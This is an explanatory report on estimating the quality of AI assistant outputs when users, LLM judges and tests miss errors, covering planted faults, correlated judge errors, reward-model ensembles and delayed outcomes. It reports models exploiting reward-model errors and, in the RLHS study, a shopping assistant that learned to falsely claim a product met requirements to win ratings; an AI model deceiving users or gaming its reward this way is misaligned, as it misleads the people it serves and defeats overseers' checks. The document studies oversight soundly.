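Planted faults may be easier to catch than the faults a model makes, because a person who writes a fault usually knows what is wrong and often chooses something a careful reader could verify. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that experts could check from the video and dropped those that required outside knowledge. This made the test fair but removed a kind of error that the experts missed in practice. For example, one video placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

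In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The first set of errors was so basic that the models found them immediately, and the test could not distinguish between the models. He then made the errors subtler, partly by deleting important information, such as the explanation of how a study calculated its main measure. With the revised set, the best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions.

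An operator who had used only the first set would have estimated f to be close to zero. With the revised set, f was 29% for the best system. Either figure may differ from the rate for natural errors, and Litvak says he doesn't know how closely his errors resemble those in real papers. He also didn't measure false alarms.

Zubeldia and colleagues used a more informative design, planting 357 errors at three levels of severity in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Each altered copy contained at most four errors, so that it would resemble a real paper. The reviewers also received clean copies, which revealed false alarms. Detection generally rose with severity. If an operator's results vary widely between subtle and blatant faults, its estimate of f depends heavily on how difficult the items are. Zubeldia and colleagues warn that their planted errors may not match the mix that occurs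 naturally.

Easy test items can hide most of a decline in quality. Suppose users accept planted faults half as often as natural ones. The operator would measure f as 0.20 and calculate q as 0.86 in World A, compared with 0.325 and 0.83 in World B. The estimate of q would fall by 3 points while true quality fell by 20. The rise in the measured f would be a much better warning than the corrected estimate, so the operator should track f separately.

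More realistic faults can come from the model itself. When experts find a bad output in an audit, the operator can show it to other reviewers. These faults have the style and difficulty of real ones, but they include only errors the auditors could find.

### Testing what users actually see

Known-answer prompts have a different weakness, because the operator may send them to something other than the product people use. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a test of seven chatbots before the November US elections, in which researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked about candidates and voting rules. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were inaccurate or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. For example, when asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude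 gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

One in three of Claude's answers to voting questions was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. The researchers ran part of the test through an API, an interface that lets software send prompts directly to a model. Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers through the API with those on the website and found similar results.

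If that comparison was sound, the interface does not explain Claude's errors. But the objection was reasonable, because a consumer product may add instructions, web searches or warnings that the underlying model lacks. Meta made a similar complaint in 2024 because Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* had tested Llama 2, a model for developers. Meta said its public assistant mostly directed people to election authorities when given the same prompts. Proof News later tried the consumer versions of Claude and ChatGPT, and its *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that some of their answers were more accurate than those from the API versions.

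An operator can avoid this dispute by sending its test items through the same app, settings and account type that its users have. If that is too slow for every item, the operator can send a random subset through both this route and the faster one, and compare the answers.

The operator also has to decide beforehand what counts as wrong. In another election test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), 29% of the answers to general English questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. That is about twice the 13.9% in the other study, but more than half of the 29% were only incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate and outdated answers made up 12%. The operator also has to keep the answer key current, because a model that gives this year's deadline will fail a test based on last year's.

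Even a well-maintained set of items covers only the faults that its writers had in mind. Anthropic's *election safeguards update* describes a test with 600 prompts, half of them harmful requests and half legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The test measured whether the models followed Anthropic's election policy, so a model that gave a voter the wrong registration deadline could still pass. A random expert audit may find a kind of fault that nobody anticipated, and the operator can then add test items for it.

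### Planting faults without harming users

The most direct way to estimate f for real users is to show them wrong answers on purpose, which is hard to justify. If an operator planted 400 faults in World B, users would accept about 260 of them. A false registration deadline might keep someone from voting, and a false drug dose might injure someone. A later correction would not reach everyone in time, and some users would already have passed the wrong answer on.

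Airports avoid this problem by revealing the test immediately. When a screener reports a projected threat, the system displays a message that the threat was fictional, and the screener examines the bag again without the projected image. This works for AI outputs only if the operator can withdraw the fault before anyone acts on it. For example, code review software could reveal a planted bug as soon as the reviewer approves the change, and block the change from going live. A chat service has no equivalent point at which to reveal the fault, because a user may read an answer and close the window.

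Immediate disclosure also changes the behaviour the operator is trying to measure. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, participants who received payment and immediate feedback followed far fewer wrong answers than those who received neither. People in the test may become more careful than other users, which is good for them but would make the measured f too low for everyone else. One solution is to count only the first planted fault each person sees. People are also more likely to miss rare things, so reviewers who see many planted faults may catch a larger share of natural ones than ordinary users do.

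It is safer to pay reviewers who have agreed to receive some planted faults and whose decisions affect nobody. The operator mixes the faults and known-good outputs with a random sample of ordinary outputs, then calculates q from the reviewers' own a, s and f. If the reviewers had the same s and f as the experts in the teaching-video study and accepted 80% of ordinary outputs, q would be (0.80 − 0.56) / (0.90 − 0.56), or about 0.71.

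Combining the reviewers' f with the users' acceptance rate gives a wrong estimate of q if the two groups accept bad outputs at different rates. For example, paid reviewers might accept only 25% of bad outputs, while users in World B accept 65%. Using 0.25 for f and the users' figures for the rest would give a q of 0.85, when the true value is 0.60.

Once the operator has a sound estimate of q, it can find the users' f without planting any faults among them. It needs s, which it can measure by showing users known-good outputs, and a rearranged acceptance formula:

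f = (a − q·s) / (1 − q)

In World B, this gives (0.80 − 0.60 × 0.90) / 0.40 = 0.65. But the estimates of q and s have to be precise, especially when most outputs are good. In World A, a one-point error in q changes f by about 2.5 points, and a one-point error in s changes it by 4.

The operator can also look for real questions whose answers it already knows. Many users of the example assistant might ask about registration deadlines before an election. The operator could compare every reply with the official dates and record whether the user accepted it. This would give s and f for that topic from the model's own mistakes. Those values might not hold for other topics, but the operator would not have misled anyone on purpose, and it could send a correction to users who received a wrong date.

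## Disagreement among independent measures of quality

Expert audits and known-answer items both require someone who knows the right verdict. Without such a person, an operator can still compare several imperfect measures. The example assistant's operator may already have user acceptance, an LLM judge's grades and automated test results for the same answers, so the comparison takes almost no extra work. It can establish more when the measures make their mistakes on different answers.

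### What disagreement proves

When a user accepts an answer and the judge rejects it, one of them is wrong, but when both accept it, they may both be right or both be wrong. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a theory on this asymmetry between disagreement, which rules out some possibilities, and complete agreement, which rules out none.

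Suppose users accept 80% of answers, the judge accepts 85%, and both accept 72%. Users and the judge then disagree on 21% of answers. One of them is wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates add up to at least 21%, and at least one of them has an error rate of 10.5% or more. The true total could be far higher, because they don't disagree when both are wrong.

These figures also limit q, the share of good outputs. If at least one of the two is right about every answer, the 72% that both accept are good and the 7% that both reject are bad, so q lies between 72% and 93%. But if both could be wrong about the same answers, up to 15% of the total, q could be anywhere from 57% to 100%, a range that includes its values in both World A and World B.

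Similar reasoning works for graders who choose among several labels. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives an example in which two graders, GPT-4 and a human panel, compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, they decided whether answer A was better, B was better, or the two were tied. One grader chose A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times.

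If both graders are right on at least 70% of the pairs with each true label, there can be at most 3/0.7 = 4.3 true ties, because a grader who names three ties can be right about at most three. Likewise, A can be better in at most 4/0.7 = 5.7 pairs and B in at most 10/0.7 = 14.3. These limits add up to 24.3, but there are 25 pairs, so at least one grader must fall below 70% on at least one label, whatever the right answers are.

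Corrada-Emmanuel reports that even a requirement of 50% would set off the alarm, but the published counts contradict this. If the grader who labeled three pairs as ties were right every time, the other grader would still be right on 75% of the A pairs, 56% of the B pairs and all the ties.

Such an alarm doesn't require the graders' errors to be independent, and it gives no false alarms as long as every question has a right answer. But it can't identify which grader is at fault, and it doesn't go off when all the graders make the same mistake. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) describes an earlier version for three language models that graded a fourth model's arithmetic.

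### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Three measures are enough to work out how accurate each one is, provided their errors are independent. This means that, among good answers and among bad answers alike, one measure is equally likely to be wrong whether or not another is wrong.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time, an automated test 80%, and users 70%. For simplicity, each is equally accurate on good and bad answers. The operator sees their votes but doesn't know these accuracies.

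If each acceptance is a vote of +1 and each rejection a vote of −1, the product of two votes on the same answer is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. The average product over many answers is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, which the operator can calculate without knowing whether any answer is right.

To see what this average reveals, define a measure's score as the share of its votes that are right minus the share that are wrong:

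score = 2 × accuracy − 1

The scores are 0.8 for the judge, 0.6 for the test and 0.4 for users. Two votes agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the errors are independent, the average product for a pair therefore equals the product of the two scores:

- judge and test: 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48
- judge and users: 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32
- test and users: 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

The operator observes only 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two averages that involve the judge and dividing by the third cancels the other scores:

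(judge's score)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

The judge's score is then 0.8, so its accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for the test and 70% for users. The operator can use these accuracies to obtain q from any of the three acceptance rates, as in the Rogan–Gladen correction.

A score of −0.8 would also satisfy the equation. Three measures that were usually wrong would produce the same agreements as three that were usually right, so the operator has to assume the measures are better than chance. The calculation also fails when a measure is no better than chance, because two of the three averages are then close to zero.

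### What a shared blind spot does

A shared blind spot is a set of outputs on which several measures err in the same direction. Suppose that on 20% of answers the judge, the test and users all give the same wrong vote, and that on the other 80% they behave as before. The judge's true accuracy then falls from 90% to 0.8 × 90% = 72%.

On the blind-spot answers the measures always agree, so each product is +1. The average for the judge and the test becomes 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.584, and the other two averages become 0.456 and 0.392. Solving as before gives the judge a score of √(0.584 × 0.456 / 0.392) ≈ 0.82, or an accuracy of about 91%.

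| | True accuracy, no blind spot | Calculated accuracy, no blind spot | True accuracy, 20% blind spot | Calculated accuracy, 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 90% | 90% | 72% | 91% |
| Automated test | 80% | 80% | 64% | 85% |
| Users | 70% | 70% | 56% | 78% |

All three measures have become worse, but the method's estimates for all three have improved. Watching only the agreement rate would mislead an operator in the same way, because the judge and the test now agree on 79% of answers, up from 74%.

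The error carries over to q. If the blind-spot answers are all bad ones that look good, and 60% of all answers are good, as in World B, the judge accepts 76% of answers. Correcting that figure with the judge's calculated accuracy gives a q of about 0.82, so the operator would believe the assistant was in World A.

### Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter

Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a model to estimate how often individual clinicians made mistakes when several had assessed the same patients. Each observer has a separate error rate for each true category, so a quality measure treated as an observer may accept bad outputs more often than it rejects good ones. The model assumes that these rates are the same for every case in a category and that observers err independently given the true category.

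Their method starts with a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote. It uses that guess to estimate each observer's error rates, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the results settle. More accurate observers get more weight. If there are two equally likely categories and an observer is right with probability p on each, that observer's weight is log(p/(1 − p)). For the judge, test and users, the weights are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the judge has almost as much weight as the other two combined.

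Giving each measure its own error rates does not solve the blind-spot problem. Three yes-or-no measures can produce eight patterns of votes, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (q, plus an s and an f for each measure). In the example above, one solution fits all eight frequencies exactly but puts q at 0.75 and the judge's f at 0.21, when the true values are 0.60 and 0.55. Because the fit is perfect, more data would not expose the error. A fourth measure would give more equations than unknowns, which can reveal some kinds of dependence.

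Hui and Walter (1980) showed that two tests are enough to estimate disease rates and the tests' error rates if there are two groups with different rates of disease. They assumed that the tests err independently given a person's true condition, and that each test has the same error rates in both groups. Each group supplies three independent numbers, and these six numbers determine six unknowns: two disease rates and two error rates for each test.

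An operator could use two products or two languages as the groups, provided that s and f are the same in both. Comparing last month with this month would not work, because it would require assuming that users accept bad outputs as often as they did before, which is what the operator wants to check.

A few labels can help with some of these problems. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026) used a version of the Dawid–Skene model to combine the views of three language models that debated a question. About 25 labelled questions were enough to estimate how reliable each model was. A model that was usually wrong received a negative weight, so its support for an answer counted against that answer. If a model behaves well on the labelled questions and badly later, the approach fails until someone estimates the model's reliability again.

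Their data also show that real measures can be far from independent. The three models were correct on roughly 74%, 68% and 68% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about 7% of the time, but the actual figure was 18%. The models had read one another's arguments, which may explain some of the gap, and all three probably erred on the same hard questions.

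### How often language models make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies may not be independent, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often on two large collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same option 60% of the time on average. Chance would give a third, since each question had three wrong options. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

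Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. Mistakes in the answer key would contribute to this, because two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

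When an LLM judge makes the same error as the model it grades, it marks the wrong answer as correct, so shared errors inflate its grades. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated that of stronger models. They recommend checking each combination of judge and model against true labels.

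Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy. Two models that are each right 80% of the time will often agree even if their errors are independent. On questions with four options, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance. The measure corrects for this as Cohen's kappa does, so 75% observed agreement would give a value of about 0.28. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option instead of only their final choices.

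Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models. All nine gave higher grades to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family estimated that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even across developers. If an operator replaces both judges with more capable models, each may therefore make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors may be common to both. Both studies measured similarity mainly with multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether two mistakes are the same, so their results can't be used to estimate how often two judges miss the same flaw in a long report.

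### Lessons from reward-model ensembles

Researchers saw the same problem earlier with reward models. A language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes during training. An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reported encouraging early results from training five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which set the starting values and the order of the data. When the researchers gave each output the lowest of its five scores and chose the highest-ranked output, quality no longer fell as selection became stricter. In reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for moving too far from the original model. They measured quality throughout with a larger reward model as a substitute for ground truth.

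*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preference data and examined the trained models' outputs. It compared ensembles of reward models that shared their initial training on general text with ensembles of reward models that each went through that training separately. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored summaries chosen by a single reward model above the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for the ensemble with shared initial training and 90% for the ensemble with separate training.

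Reward models that were trained separately still shared some errors. Assistants trained against the ensemble learned to put about half of their answers in list form, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but when the aim was factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models gave higher scores to these changes, so the ensemble did too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training led to outputs very different from the reward models' training data, and that the reward models all made the same errors in scoring them.

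Later ensemble designs use fewer computing resources by letting the members share most of one network, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes. Sharing may make the members less independent, given how much Eisenstein and colleagues gained from separate initial training.

### What users know and judges miss

Users know what they wanted and sometimes find out whether the answer worked, which no judge can learn from general training. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether users' written complaints help a model repair its answers. They planted faults, such as a missing safety condition in a database command, in answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a language model write the complaints. They also collected 1,000 complaints from real conversations. For each answer, a model attempted one repair with the complaint and one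 without it.

| | Fault fixed without complaint | Fault fixed with complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted faults, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then asked an LLM judge to compare the two repairs in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the fault. On the real conversations, the judge picked the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. In the rest, it called a tie or picked the answer that still had the fault.

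Judges seem to struggle most with faults they could not have fixed themselves. When the larger model judged the smaller model's repairs, it chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the planted fault unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the complaint to fix it.

The evidence from real conversations is weaker than the evidence from planted faults. Another language model judged whether each repair had addressed the complaint, and its verdicts agreed well with human verdicts on the planted faults (Cohen's kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues also studied explicit complaints, which contain much more information than a thumbs-up and which users make only about faults they notice.

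Many dissatisfied users never complain outright. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tried to detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message. They used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the responses that disappointed them, and 17.8% of the 824 user messages followed such a response. Random flags would therefore be correct 17.8% of the time. The best detectors' flags were correct about 33% of the time, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds.

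Some detectors of user dissatisfaction did better when they considered how a message differed from the user's previous one. For example, one user asked for an Instagram bio for a watch shop, then replied to the response with only "SHORTER". The word reveals little by itself, but the abrupt change in style suggests dissatisfaction. The ranking of the detectors is uncertain because the sample of conversations is small. They also detect dissatisfaction, which is different from error in the response.

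### When models that used to agree start to disagree

A rise in disagreement can be informative even when nobody knows which model is right. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use it to monitor models that sort inputs into categories. Many slightly different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly agree on familiar inputs, but may disagree on new kinds of input, where the training data do not settle the answer. The method, called D3M, has three steps:

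1. The operator trains a main model along with a range of plausible alternatives to its final layer.
2. The operator draws 1,000 batches of familiar data that were not used in training. For each batch, the software samples 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the main model.
3. The software repeats the calculation on each new batch. It raises an alarm if the highest disagreement rate falls in, say, the top 5% of the rates from familiar data.

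These steps don't need labels for the new data. Tests that compare only the old and new inputs would also flag harmless changes, such as more patients from a group that the model already handles well.

Nguyen and colleagues proved guarantees for an idealised version of the method with yes-or-no predictions. If no alternative model that fits well disagrees with the main model more often than before, the chance of a false alarm is at most the chosen 5% plus an amount that shrinks rapidly as the training set grows. If the highest possible disagreement rate is greater on the new data, the method will detect the change with high probability, given enough data. But if the alternatives already disagreed with the main model just as much on the old data, the method will usually miss a harmful change, however many new inputs arrive.

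The proof linking disagreement to accuracy also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same. Under concept drift, as in the web-shop example, the models could keep agreeing on predictions that had become wrong.

The researchers tested D3M on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, with models that predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 remained about as accurate in later years, and D3M raised few alarms while several other methods raised more. Another model, trained on patients aged 18 to 52, became much less accurate as the researchers added patients over 85. D3M and all the methods it was compared with detected that decline. On the hospital data, D3M's advantage was therefore mainly that it raised fewer false alarms.

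On a heart-disease dataset, D3M detected a known decline 69% of the time with batches of 50 patients and 99% of the time with batches of 200. With batches of 50, the rate varied widely between runs. These figures cover only runs that kept false alarms on familiar data below 10%.

An operator of a language assistant could adapt the idea by training several judges on the same expert audits and tracking how often they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models that were equally accurate on the original data disagreed more and more as training changed the outputs, which is the pattern this monitor is meant to detect. But the reward models all gave high scores to the lists and the longer summaries, so the monitor would have missed those faults.

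### Choosing measures that fail for different reasons

Measures are more likely to fail separately when they rely on different information. Two judges that read the same transcript can both accept an agent's false claim that it changed a booking, even if different companies built them. A check of the booking database would detect the false claim, but would not show that the agent had misunderstood which flight the customer wanted. The customer would probably notice that mistake, at least after reading the confirmation.

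The operator can use outputs that experts have already audited to test whether two measures miss the same bad answers. In World A, experts found 80 bad answers in 400 audits, and users had accepted 32 of them. Those 32 matter most when choosing a second measure, because user acceptance failed to catch them. The table compares two candidates.

| | Bad answers caught (of 80) | Caught among those users accepted (of 32) |
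|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 44 | 4 |
| Database check | 32 | 16 |

The judge catches more bad answers overall, but most of them are answers that users reject anyway. If its errors were independent of users' errors, it would catch about 55% of the 32 bad answers that users accept, or 18. The database check catches fewer bad answers overall but is much more useful alongside user acceptance. The operator should also compare how many good answers each candidate rejects.

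This comparison has to come from a random audit, because auditing only the answers on which the measures disagree would miss every answer that they all wrongly accept. Auditing only disagreements is also a poor use of an audit budget.

Training can also make measures fail together. When Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their trained models with a reward model built from the same preference data, it missed some of the decline that a separate language model detected. An operator who trains on acceptance should keep at least one measure out of training, preferably one that doesn't learn from user ratings. The operator should also repeat the comparison with expert audits after each major release.

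## Outcomes that arrive later

Some errors that users, judges and automated tests all miss show up later, for example when a programmer reverts a code change that passed review or a doctor revises a diagnosis that an AI system suggested. These delayed outcomes can expose a mistaken acceptance without anyone auditing the output.

### Linking a later event to an earlier acceptance

To use these events, the operator has to record which output each one goes back to, and allow for events that have other causes.

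| Later event | What it may reveal | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| A programmer reverts or rewrites code | A fault in the accepted code | A change of plans |
| A customer reopens a support case | An answer that did not solve the problem | A new question |
| A doctor revises a diagnosis | A wrong first diagnosis | New symptoms |
| A user leaves | A series of bad answers | Price, or the end of a project |

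Suppose a share b of accepted outputs are bad, and a share v of those lead to a visible failure. A share g of the accepted good outputs lead to the same event for some other reason. Then

failure rate = b·v + (1 − b)·g

In World A, 10% of accepted answers are bad, compared with 32.5% in World B. The acceptance rate is 80% in both, but if v is 50% and g is 2%, the failure rate is 6.8% in World A and 17.6% in World B. An operator can estimate v and g by tracking the outcomes of answers that experts have already audited. Delayed outcomes help little in estimating s, however, because rejected answers usually have no consequences to track.

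### Why recent groups look better than they are

The usual way to track delayed outcomes is to group outputs by the week users accepted them and follow each group over time. Recent groups look better because many of their failures have not appeared yet.

Suppose 80,000 accepted answers a week normally lead to 4,000 reopened cases, or 5%. Of these cases, 40% are reopened within one week of the answer, 70% within two, 90% within three and all within four. At the start of week 5, the operator releases a new version that raises the eventual reopening rate to 6%. The table shows what the operator would see soon afterwards.

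| Week of acceptance | Weeks of follow-up | Cases reopened so far | Rate so far | Share of failures normally visible by then | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4,000 | 5.0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 3 | 3,600 | 4.5% | 90% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 2 | 3,360 | 4.2% | 70% | 6.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 1,920 | 2.4% | 40% | 6.0% |

The failure rate so far falls every week, which looks like steady improvement. To account for failures that have not yet appeared, the operator divides each week's rate by the share of eventual failures that older groups had shown at the same age. For week 6, that is 2.4% / 0.40 = 6.0%. Insurers use much the same method to estimate the cost of accidents that customers have not yet reported. Dividing also magnifies chance variation, so a margin of ±0.1 points on the week 6 rate becomes nearly ±0.3 points.

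This works only if failures keep surfacing at the same speed. Suppose the new version's faults are subtler and only 25% surface in the first week. Week 6 would then show 1,200 reopened cases, or 1.5%, and the corrected rate would be 3.75%. The operator would conclude that the new version was better, when it was worse. Comparing every group at the same age, such as one week, avoids the division but leads to the same wrong conclusion here (1.5% against the usual 2.0%), and the operator would discover the mistake only by waiting longer.

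Follow-up can also end early, for instance when a customer closes an account. Suppose 200 of 10,000 accepted answers fail in the first week, the operator then loses track of 2,000 others, and 120 of the remaining 7,800 fail in the second week. A simple count gives 320 failures, or 3.2%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who drop out of a study, instead multiplies the chances of getting through each week:

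1 − (1 − 200/10,000) × (1 − 120/7,800) ≈ 3.5%

The method assumes that the lost answers would have failed as often as the others. That is doubtful if customers closed their accounts because of bad answers, so the operator should count departures as a separate outcome.

### When an early signal can stand in for a late one

Medical researchers have long looked for early measurements that could spare them the wait for a treatment's later outcomes. Such a measurement is called a surrogate. Blood pressure, for example, can stand in for stroke. User acceptance is a surrogate in this sense, and a new model version corresponds to the treatment.

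The statistician Ross Prentice set a standard for surrogates in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A test of whether the treatment changes the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, the main requirement is that the surrogate capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. If Y is the outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment, this means

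P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

In words, once someone knows the surrogate, knowing the treatment doesn't improve the prediction. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

Acceptance fails this requirement when World A changes to World B. Accepted answers are less likely to be good in World B, so knowing the version helps predict quality even when we know the answer was accepted.

But a surrogate can fail the requirement and still be useful. If q falls to 0.60 while users judge as they did in World A, the share of accepted answers that are good falls from 90% to 77%. The requirement fails again, but acceptance also drops, correctly signaling the decline. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic.

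Passing the statistical test is not proof either. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that the model behind the criteria omits common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. For example, easy questions make both acceptance and a good outcome more likely, even if acceptance does nothing to produce that outcome.

### The surrogate paradox

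A treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* calls this the surrogate paradox and gives the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats would reduce deaths among heart-attack survivors, since those with many irregular beats were more likely to die. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate measure. After an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients who took flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991).

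Most of the excess deaths came from arrhythmia, the problem the drugs were meant to control. Fainting, the need for a pacemaker and several other non-fatal events were about equally common in both groups, so doctors who followed only these milder outcomes would also have missed the danger.

The same reversal can happen with an AI assistant. Suppose a new version moves the example assistant from World A to a q of 0.70, an s of 0.90 and an f of 0.70. Acceptance rises from 80% to 84%, while the share of good answers falls from 80% to 70%. Accepted answers are still better than rejected ones (75% are good, compared with 44%), so an operator who checked only for that difference would release the worse version.

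A new version can cause this through a change that affects the outcome but not acceptance, such as leaving out a warning that few users read. It can also raise acceptance among users who had been right to reject its answers, for example through a friendlier tone, and each of those additional acceptances does harm.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, produced a similar gap with an AI shopping assistant. They trained one version on ratings given at the end of each conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirements. A language model played the customer and supplied the ratings for both versions.

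They then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could learn about the products only from the assistant. They decided whether to buy and rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

Liang and colleagues also calculated the true utility of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that did not meet the requirement scored −1. For a product that met the requirement, the score was the lowest price of any such product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest one scored 1.

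| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received almost the same first ratings, so an operator relying on those ratings would have had no reason to avoid the worse one. The worse assistant's average utility was below zero, which means its users would have done better on average by buying nothing. First ratings correlated significantly with utility only for the better assistant.

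Liang and colleagues' explanation is that someone who rates a conversation immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Training on such ratings rewards the assistant for raising expectations, for instance by falsely claiming that a television has 8K resolution. A simulated outcome removes this reward because the outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant promised.

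The experiment did not test training on real delayed outcomes. Participants learned the result within the same session, before they could forget the conversation or blame something else. Those who bought nothing received no further information, so their second ratings could not reflect whether the assistant had wrongly put them off a suitable product.

### Combining several early signals

Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed the surrogate index for experiments whose outcomes take years. It predicts the long-term outcome from several short-term outcomes, called surrogates, instead of relying on one. In their main example, a job-training programme in California, employment during the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

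An operator could apply the method as follows:

1. Take older data that contain both the early signals and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the signals.
2. Give users the old or the new version at random, and record the same early signals.
3. Use the model to predict each user's outcome, and compare the average predictions for the two versions.

Suppose 20% of users who have to repeat a question cancel within six months, compared with 3% of those who don't. If 30% of users have to repeat a question with the old version and 40% with the new one, the predicted cancellation rate is 0.70 × 3% + 0.30 × 20% = 8.1% for the old version and 9.8% for the new one. The operator would have a warning months before the cancellations, even if both versions had the same acceptance rate.

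The method relies on three assumptions. Users must receive the versions at random, or at least in a way the operator can adjust for. The signals must together capture the version's whole effect on the outcome, which is Prentice's requirement applied to the full set. The relation between signals and outcome in the older data must still hold.

Divergence breaks the last of these assumptions. If the new version sounds so convincing that misled users don't ask again, the users who stay quiet are less satisfied as a group than before. If 8% of them cancel instead of 3%, the true cancellation rate for the new version would be 12.8%, not 9.8%. More early signals would help only if at least one reflected the change. The operator therefore has to compare the predictions with the real outcomes as they arrive, and refit the model when the two differ.

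### Twice as much code and no rise in reverts

Software companies have unusually good records of delayed outcomes, because their version history shows when someone undoes a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier one, fell slightly as a share of the total.

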